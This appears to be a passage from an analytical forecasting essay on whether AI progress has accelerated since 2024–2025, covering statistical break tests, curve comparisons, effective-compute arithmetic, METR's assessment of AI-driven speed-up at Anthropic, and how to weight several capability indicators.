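Simulation is a better way to correct for the search when data are scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used it on a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test only proposes experiments, and a fixed coding agent runs them. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs, so a model with a multiplier of 2 needs half as much.

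They computed F at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To check how often chance alone would produce such a value, they generated 3,000 artificial series with no break by resampling the residuals around the single line, then repeated the search on each. Fewer than one series in a thousand produced an F that large. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% CI 6.6 to 54) and has doubled every 3.0 months since (1.7 to 5.0).

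The correction changes the conclusion for their second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores how quickly the model reached them. Its largest F was 7.2, on the same date. An ordinary F table for 17 models would put the probability of a value that large below 1%, but it came up in 12% of the simulations. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. The same models on the same tasks show a sharp acceleration only when the measure rewards speed.

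The fit uses a small sample of 17 frontier models, only six of them from before the break, on eight tasks. When the tasks and runs were resampled, the break fell at the December date in just 48% of draws and at a nearby release in most of the others. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months includes this uncertainty because the break date was re-estimated in every draw. Holding the date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months, which would overstate the precision. The evidence that a break occurred is fairly robust, since 82% of draws still showed one when the two newest models were left out.

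This is weak evidence that the ECI itself sped up in late 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against each model's ECI instead of its release date, and the trend broke at the same model. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 afterwards. If general capability had simply started rising faster, models would have moved along the old line more quickly and the plot would have stayed straight. So this skill has sped up relative to the index, which may matter a great deal for AI research.

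### The acceleration of 2024

The evidence for an earlier break is better. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to 17 frontier records in data from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit had the bend at 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The same method gave a 40% acceleration from October 2024 for METR's time horizons.

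Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. These margins are modest for 17 data points, and applying the usual small-sample correction to Epoch's AIC figures would cut the bent line's advantage from 5.2 to about 2.7. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

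Epoch connects the acceleration with reasoning models, but it dates the bend to April 2024, before any had been released. OpenAI released the first on 12 September 2024, and the 90% interval for the bend ends on 19 August. Ho and colleagues, whose earlier data gave a speed-up of 1.95 times, also found the bend in April 2024. Both estimates are probably early because both methods force the two segments to meet. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning models and other models rise by 14 and 6 points a year. The reasoning line is already 4.7 points higher in September 2024, and the two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. A continuous line can't jump, so it has to start bending months early to reach the reasoning models' scores. An event in April 2024 is therefore unlikely to explain the break.

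This also explains why Epoch's figures for the faster period differ. The 15.5 points a year is the slope of the second half of a bent line, and part of that slope reflects the jump. The 14 points a year comes from reasoning models alone. The 14-point figure is more suitable for a forecast that starts in September 2026, because nearly every leading model is now a reasoning model and the jump is over.

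### Comparing whole curves

A break test only checks whether two lines fit the data better than one, but progress might instead accelerate smoothly, without a distinct date of change. Epoch's April 2026 study therefore compared eight candidate curves by how well each would have predicted later scores. This method is called expanding-window validation, and a few ECI records are enough to illustrate it.

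A straight line fitted only to the seven reasoning records up to 7 October 2025 rises by 12.7 points a year. Four new records arrived in the next six months. The line predicts scores of 153.1, 153.9, 155.8 and 156.8 for their release dates, and the actual scores were 153.1, 155.1, 156.2 and 158.6. The forecasts were too low by 0.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 1.8 points, a root-mean-square error of 1.1 points. The next step is to add the eighth record, refit the line and forecast the six months after that record. Repeating this until the data run out and averaging the errors over all the windows gives the line's average error. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest average error when every curve is tested this way.

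Unlike an ordinary comparison of fit, this test doesn't reward a flexible curve for bending to match the points it was fitted to. But successive windows overlap, so a dozen windows provide much less evidence than a dozen independent tests would. Epoch also re-estimates old ECI scores, so the early windows contain a little information from later data.

Epoch AI required at least four or five points before the first forecast and settled on errors six months ahead as the main criterion in advance. The candidates were:

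- a single straight line
- two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a straight line with an optional bend
- a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date

Epoch ran these tests on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of data points alone can make progress appear to accelerate. For example, if developers release models more often, the list of records gets denser and progress can look faster. In one version, Epoch therefore filled in a value for every day between records. The conclusions were much the same in all four versions.

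The pair of independent lines best predicted the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. A single straight line best predicted WeirdML. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not concentrated on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

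The result favoring the two lines is less decisive than it sounds. To test it, Epoch removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data for the daily versions, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves met that threshold on each measure. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. Epoch decided to separate reasoning models from the rest after seeing that they were different, and no one could have drawn the second line in June 2024, when the ECI validation begins.

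The study provides strong evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence that it has been linear since then. The running forecast assumes a straight line for another sixteen months. A mild quadratic could be about as accurate six months ahead and still predict a value several points higher for December 2027.

### The case for a plateau

Epoch's list doesn't include a curve that levels off smoothly. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons and argued that a plateau explains the data about as well as continued exponential growth.

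Their simpler model is a single S-curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs determine how steep the curve is and when it rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half of γ. The curve fitted to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

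The second model treats ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The quality of the base model and the quality of its reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, and reasoning quality counts only when reasoning is switched on. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially as long as a new curve keeps taking over from the previous one, and levels off once the final curve passes its inflection point. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

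The proof shows that a long exponential record does not rule out a plateau. But the plateau in the proof comes from assuming only two technologies. The paper acknowledges this and says the main question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, which can't be determined from any curve.

The fit is also less impressive than it looks. The simple S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are in minutes squared, so the newest models dominate them. Missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 20% adds about 650 times as much squared error as missing GPT-4's 5 minutes by 20%. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which weights the two misses equally. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, that their main model has more parameters, and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

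Given later scores, the single S-curve has very probably failed. In June 2025 the longest horizons were around 100 minutes, so an S-curve with its inflection point then has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and Epoch's copy of METR's data puts its horizon at 289 minutes. Its interval, 109 to 1,225 minutes, includes the ceiling, so that result alone is weak evidence against the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours (5 to 66). METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about five hours, less than half of the Opus 4.6 estimate.

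The two-technology model is harder to test, because it agreed with METR's exponential until July 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. METR's November horizons come from the enlarged suite, so they can't be used to test the old projection.

The ECI has scores from after July, which can stand in for the missing horizons. Once the reasoning component has passed its inflection point, it can at most double, so the whole horizon can do little more than double after June 2026. By Epoch's old rule of thumb, one doubling corresponds to about 5 ECI points. The June record was 162.5, so the final record could reach perhaps 168 to 170. For two months this limit looked possible, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored slightly below the June record. Then Astra scored 167 in September, which was most of the increase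 the plateau allows. The conversion from horizons to ECI points is loose, so Astra doesn't refute the plateau, but a record well above 170 would make it very hard to defend.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose the ECI did speed up, from 14 points a year to 20. The record at the end of 2027 would then be 8 points above the baseline. How soon could a forecaster tell? The standard error of a fitted slope, meaning the typical distance between the estimated slope and the true one, is

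standard error = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the noise in each score, tᵢ are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. A noise of 1.5 points is reasonable for the ECI. The 13 records scatter around Epoch's line by about 1.2 points, and the interval for a single score such as Claude Fable 5's implies an error of about 2. For six evenly spaced releases over T years, the sum under the root is 0.7T², so the standard error is 1.79 / T.

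| Time covered by six releases | Standard error, points a year | Difference between 14 and 20, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.2 | 0.8 | 13% |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 1.7 | 39% |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 92% |

The last column gives the probability that the measured slope would differ significantly from 14 at the 5% level if the true rate were 20, treating the 14 as known exactly. After three months, a measured slope of 20 would have a 95% interval from about 6 to 34, which includes both a sharp slowdown and a doubling of the earlier rate. It takes about ten months to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the speed-up began with Astra, the forecaster should not expect to confirm it before July 2027.

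Ho and colleagues got more encouraging results with simulated data, where their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months at moderate noise. But a doubling is a larger change than 14 to 20, and their method raised an alarm whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio, without testing for significance. It raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change in trend, and in up to 54% under some settings. At the 38% rate, even a method that caught every real acceleration would be only about 2.6 times as likely to raise an alarm when progress had accelerated as when it hadn't. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which increased about fourfold when noise went from half the baseline level to four times that level. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

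Frontier records make the problem harder than the table suggests, partly because they are scarce. At one every 53 days, six records span nearly nine months, and a three-month period includes only one or two.

The errors in successive record scores are not independent. A model sets a record partly because it is good and partly because its estimated score came out high. The next model has to beat that inflated score, so the next record tends to arrive late. The inflation also grows with the number of contenders. If five equally good models each have an error of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With ten models, it will be about 2.3 points too high. So when more companies reach the frontier in a year, the record can rise by half a point without any model being better.

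A list of record scores is also poorly suited to detecting a slowdown, because it gets no new entries when progress stops. It has none between June and September 2026, although several strong models released in that period narrowly missed the record. Carrying the best score forward to each day, as Epoch did in one version of its data, makes such a gap visible as a flat stretch. Fitting the trend to the few best models of each quarter would use more of the evidence, but it would answer a slightly different question.

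The baseline has to stay fixed whichever data the forecaster uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends defining the trend over a set period. If the forecaster refits it every time a model comes out, a steady acceleration raises the baseline along with the scores, and the newest model never appears far above the trend even when progress has doubled in speed. The running forecast therefore keeps the baseline at 14 points a year, which, starting from Astra's score, gives a projected record of about 178.5 on 1 July 2027. At 20 points a year, the projection would be 183.5.

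## Explaining why scores and compute diverge

It is unclear whether the public index has risen faster since October 2025. The evidence for a speed-up is stronger at Anthropic, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. How long the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. It may continue for years if researchers have become better at finding new methods. But if Anthropic mostly moved compute from one stage of training to another, the gain will stop when the move is complete.

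### Adding up effective compute

Suppose developers increase training compute fivefold a year and improve algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Now suppose growth in training compute falls to 2.5-fold while the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year. If 14 points still take a 15-fold increase in effective compute, efficiency must be growing 15 / 2.5 = 6-fold a year. The forecaster has inferred this doubling of the growth factor from scores and compute, without observing any new algorithms.

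The inference assumes that the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

points a year = s × log₁₀(compute growth × efficiency growth)

With 14 points from a 15-fold increase, s is 14 / 1.176, or 11.9 points per tenfold increase. Ho and colleagues' equation has the same form. It fits record scores that rise in a straight line while compute grows exponentially, but it assumes that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. If some methods help mainly in very large training runs, part of the apparent efficiency gain depends on compute and would shrink along with it.

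By the same formula, if compute growth falls to 2.5-fold and efficiency growth stays at threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold and the index rises by 10.4 points a year. The record on 31 December 2027 would then be 180.8 instead of 185.6. Threefold is only a round number chosen for the example, though. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was sixfold, and estimates from their three model families ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. The table repeats the calculation for each efficiency figure, assuming the index was rising by 14 points a year before compute growth halved.

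| Efficiency growth a year | Effective compute growth, before and after | Points a year after | Record at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5x, 2.5x | 8.0 | 177.6 |
| 3x | 15x, 7.5x | 10.4 | 180.8 |
| 6x | 30x, 15x | 11.1 | 181.8 |
| 50x | 250x, 125x | 12.2 | 183.2 |

If efficiency contributed less in the past, more of the index's rise came from compute, and a slowdown in compute growth lowers the forecast further. Still, efficiency estimates that differ by a factor of fifty produce forecasts less than 6 points apart.

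A compute slowdown could reduce the index's growth by more than this, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists the limit on how many experiments a fixed stock of chips can run at once as one of the main obstacles to rapid progress in AI software. If compute growth halved and efficiency growth dropped from threefold to twofold, the index would rise by 8.3 points a year and reach 178. The effect could also be smaller than the table shows, because the table starts the slowdown on the day of the forecast, and developers will train many of the models they release in early 2027 on chips they already have.

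A slowdown isn't certain either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026. More revenue gives these companies more money for compute, though they still have to find chips and electricity.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

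The formula gives an implausible answer for two OpenAI models released in 2025. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, with an ECI 12.4 points higher and, by Epoch's estimate, probably less training compute. At 11.9 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, that gain requires 11 times as much. Efficiency growth of threefold a year would have raised effective compute by a factor of only 1.6 in that time. Even if the two models had used equal training compute, a factor of nearly 7 would be unexplained. Efficiency would have had to grow more than 200-fold a year to account for the whole gain.

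The more likely explanation is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not. GPT-5 uses extra inference compute, and OpenAI trained it to reason with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

The anomaly mostly disappears when GPT-5 is compared with OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. GPT-5 came out eight months later and scored 7.3 points higher, a rate of about 11 points a year, which is below the trend for reasoning models. The other 5 of the 12 points are o1's lead over GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained differently and released after o1.

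Anyone who tracked only total training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be no better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could train a better model with less compute because it had so far used little for reinforcement learning, where adding compute probably improved performance more than scaling up GPT-4.5 further would have. That advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute.

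### Possible causes and what each predicts

In the formula, efficiency stands for everything that raises scores other than training compute. The simplest explanation for faster efficiency growth is that researchers are finding better training methods faster. These methods keep working once discovered, so the gains already made are permanent, although next year's discoveries may be smaller. Better methods should also help at every model size, so small models trained with them should match larger ones from a year or two earlier. Competitors should catch up as ideas spread between companies. This explanation supports extending the faster trend.

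A scale-up of reinforcement learning from a low base supports a lower forecast. Suppose reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training compute at first, 10% a year later and 50% the year after, while total training compute grows fivefold each year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold in the first year and 25-fold in the second, though a graph of total training compute would show only the steady fivefold growth. Once reinforcement learning's share settles at 50%, its compute can grow only as fast as the total.

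*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR revised its task suite in January 2026, makes a prediction of this kind. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The ECI showed no such slowdown by September 2026, when Astra scored slightly above the trend line. The slowdown could still come by the end of 2027, when the running forecast also closes.

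More inference compute can have a similar effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in the length of a model's reasoning adds 5 points. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 words of reasoning per question would add 10 points, but the next 10 points would take 10 million words. Someone also has to pay for this compute on every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. If inference compute is the cause of the higher scores, the gain should shrink when testers give old and new models the same inference budget, and progress should slow when users or testers refuse to pay more.

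These two causes are hard to tell apart in past data. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began producing models that write out their reasoning, all within the same few months. Timing alone can't show which of these changes caused an acceleration that coincided with all of them.

Developers may also be training for what tests can measure. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify. Yet it gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. If developers are training this way, the ECI could keep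 rising at its current rate while AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to verify. That would matter little for a forecast of the ECI itself, at least until the tests reach their ceilings, but it would matter a lot for any conclusion about jobs or scientific research.

Finally, AI systems may be speeding up the research that produces their successors. If AI tools double the pace of research and then stop improving, scores follow a steeper straight line. They curve upward only if each new generation of models speeds up research further. Forethought points out two obstacles to this continued acceleration: the limit on experiments and the time needed to train each generation, which could be months. It finds plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

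These causes can all produce the same past data. Take again the case where compute growth has fallen to 2.5-fold, apparent efficiency growth is sixfold and the ECI is rising by 14 points a year. Suppose that this continues until the end of 2026 and that the causes then begin to diverge. (The figures for 2027 are illustrative.)

| Cause of the divergence | Apparent efficiency growth in 2027 | Record at the end of 2027 | What should appear first |
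|---|---|---|---|
| Faster algorithmic progress | stays at 6x | 185.6 | Small models improve as much as large ones |
| Reinforcement learning from a low base | returns to 3x | 182.0 | Its share of training compute levels off |
| More inference compute | returns to 3x | 182.0 | Gains shrink at a fixed budget per question |
| Training aimed at testable tasks | stays at 6x | 185.6 | Results on untidy work lag behind |
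| AI used in AI research | rises to 12x | 189.1 | Efficiency growth itself keeps increasing |

The forecasts differ by 7 points, or half a year of progress at the current rate, and a forecaster with only the scores and compute figures could not choose between them. In practice, the causes also occur together. For instance, AI systems can help design reinforcement learning problems, and those problems are likely to have checkable answers.

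### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had data that could separate these causes. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

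METR's list of the data it received, quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- training compute in many separate domains
- past algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, lines of code and internal surveys

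Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Press accounts give different ranges for this estimate, and those ranges measure different things.

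| Speed-up | What the range describes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval of the main estimate, 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The estimates METR gets from alternative choices of analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given all its evidence |

METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Thezvi's summary calls this range a confidence interval, but no statistical procedure produced it. Bot Mutiny and Lorica both give the range from 1.1 to 2.9. A speed-up of 1.1 would have given Anthropic about one extra month of progress in a year, and a speed-up of 2.9 nearly two extra years. The estimated speed-up therefore depends on analytical choices at least as much as on noise in the scores.

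The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the later rise partly makes up for them and 1.9 is probably too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. Either way, the pooled figure suits the running forecast better, because any company can set the ECI record.

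METR's finding on compute, which thezvi quotes, concerns only the growth rate. Training compute may still have grown quickly, but no faster than before. The finding as stated doesn't rule out a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning within the same total. METR saw compute figures for separate domains and could have checked for such a shift, but readers of the public version can't. The finding also doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments.

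METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's account, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before October 2025, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% share applies to October 2026, whereas the figure of 1.9 is an average over the preceding year, so multiplying the whole year's gain by 80% would be a mistake. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which fits a one-off boost from reinforcement learning or a better training recipe.

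METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within 12 months, a period that ends about two months before the running forecast closes. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in this finding.

### Objections and replies

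A slow baseline may have inflated Anthropic's speed-up, which is the ratio of its recent rate of progress to its earlier rate. Infobae reports METR's own concern that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The lower speed-up for all developers also suggests a slow baseline. Anthropic would still have accelerated, but by less, and this correction would not change its recent pace, which is what a forecast extends.

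Another objection is that the acceleration might come from a single model. thezvi concedes that public models alone could show one large step at Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. One unusually large training run could produce such a step, and Anthropic might not repeat it soon. The main reply relies on METR's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. When these are included, the gains continue after Mythos, so a single step no longer fits the data well.

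Unreleased models have no release date, so a series might date them by the end of training instead. If it still dates older models by their release, it will look too steep at its end. Unreleased models also can't set an ECI record until Anthropic releases them. If companies start holding models back for longer, the public record can slow down while internal progress speeds up.

The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is harder to defend, because nobody can observe Anthropic working without AI over the same months. The Indian Express reported that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised the small sample and framing of another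 Anthropic survey, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it does not imply that progress is 12 times faster. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the research process twelvefold and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, as slow as before. The process then takes 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half, of the original time, so progress is about twice as fast. A sixfold speed-up of the same 55% would make progress 1.8 times as fast, and an infinite one only 2.2 times. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a doubling for the company. But unless AI also shortens the slow part, progress may not accelerate much more.

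Anthropic's own estimates give some support to a large role for AI. In August the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. However, all these numbers come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

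The AECI's focus on checkable tasks may exaggerate the change. But METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, which is one reason it thinks its estimate could be too low. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which usually makes late progress look slower. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

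Readers also have to take much of this on trust because of the redactions. Anthropic removed material from METR's full report of about 100 pages, including details of the bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. An outsider would need those estimates to separate faster algorithmic progress from a scale-up of reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and useful to competitors. He also agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it is hard to tell by exactly how much.

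METR disclosed several other weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

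The assessment is more credible because it went against expectations. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR was doubtful because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant that a large acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input. Extensive use of AI in research could be that input, and METR changed its mind after seeing non-public figures. Its change of mind is decent evidence that AI contributes a good deal, but it doesn't establish a share as precise as 80%.

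### Perplexity as a check on pretraining

A developer could help outsiders separate the causes by publishing the perplexity of its successive pretrained models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity summarises the probabilities pᵢ that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

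If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which pretraining reduces.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred loss and perplexity to task benchmarks, according to an account of the project by Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs. The team thought of pretraining as compression. A model that predicts unfamiliar text well must have found structure in the text it learned from. Perplexity also needs no marking scheme or test harness. It has no ceiling at 100%, though it does have a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly.

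Perplexity measures a result rather than an input, so it falls between the scaling indicators and the capability indicators. Forecasters can use it to measure algorithmic efficiency without any benchmark scores. If an old recipe reached a perplexity of 8 with 10²⁶ FLOP and a new one reaches 8 on the same text with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, pretraining efficiency has risen fivefold, regardless of any change in the ECI.

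If benchmark scores sped up while pretraining perplexity kept falling at its old pace, the cause would probably come from a later stage, such as reinforcement learning or inference compute. If perplexity also fell faster while compute growth stayed the same, the natural explanation would be better pretraining methods or data. Perplexity can't show whether people or AI systems found those methods.

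Such a series is easy to misread when the models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. They predict the passage equally well, but if the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 13.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. The text also has to be the same for every model and absent from all their training data, which gets harder to guarantee as developers collect more of what people have written.

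Perplexity also doesn't convert neatly into ECI points. Weights & Biases reports that small improvements in loss can produce disproportionately large changes in what a model does. A forecaster can use a perplexity series to judge whether pretraining is behind an acceleration, but needs benchmark results to estimate how many ECI points a given fall in perplexity corresponds to.

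## Deciding how much weight each indicator gets

By late November 2026 the forecaster has several possible rates of progress. Epoch's trend for the ECI is 14 points a year. On OpenAI's own version of the index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Multiplying Epoch's 14 by METR's speed-up for all developers gives about 20, and using the speed-up for Anthropic gives about 27. Slower growth in compute would suggest a rate below 14. Choosing 27 points a year instead of 14 raises the forecast for the record score at the end of 2027 by 17 points.

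An indicator should get more weight the more precise it is, the more independent its errors are of the other indicators' errors, and the more closely it bears on the question.

### Precision and shared errors

Suppose the forecaster has two estimates of the record at the end of 2027. One extends the ECI trend and has a typical error (standard deviation) of σ₁ = 3 points. The other converts METR's time horizons into ECI points and has a typical error of σ₂ = 5. Neither is biased. If the ECI trend gets weight w and the horizon estimate gets 1 − w, the combined error is smallest when

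w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0 and w is 25 / 34, or 0.74. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 2.6 points, which is better than the ECI trend manages alone.

With a correlation of 0.6, w is (25 − 9) / (34 − 18) = 1, so the horizon estimate gets no weight. Its error is then the ECI trend's error plus unrelated noise, so it adds no information to the ECI trend. Above 0.6, the formula gives the horizon estimate a negative weight. At 0.8, for example, the weights are 1.3 and −0.3. Those weights are correct if the correlation really is 0.8, but nobody knows these correlations to within 0.2, so a forecaster is wiser to give the horizon estimate zero weight than a negative one.

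Correlation also limits what a large collection of indicators can achieve. If n indicators are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five indicators whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3, independent indicators. If each has an error of 5 points, their average has an error of 4.4, compared with 2.2 if they were independent. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent indicators. Adding one indicator with independent errors would raise the effective number from 1.3 to 2.3.

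The ECI, Anthropic's AECI and OpenAI's version of the index share a method and probably many of their tests, so a correlation of 0.7 between them is easy to believe. METR's time horizons seem more independent, but Lewis's argument about reasoning-heavy tests would also apply to them.

Two indicators sometimes rely on the same data. In a review of whether AI was accelerating, Todd noted that outside estimates put Anthropic's Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, it looked like six months of progress in two months. A reader commented that both results came from the AECI, because the outside estimates had converted Anthropic's values to Epoch's scale. Mythos was on trend compared with every developer's models but ahead of trend compared with Anthropic's earlier ones.

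Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than relying on any single metric, and they think agreement between surveys, prediction markets and compute models strengthens the case for earlier dates. This reasoning is sound to the extent that the signals' errors are independent, but the experts who answer surveys and the traders who set market prices may well have looked at the same METR chart.

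### Why equal weights are hard to beat

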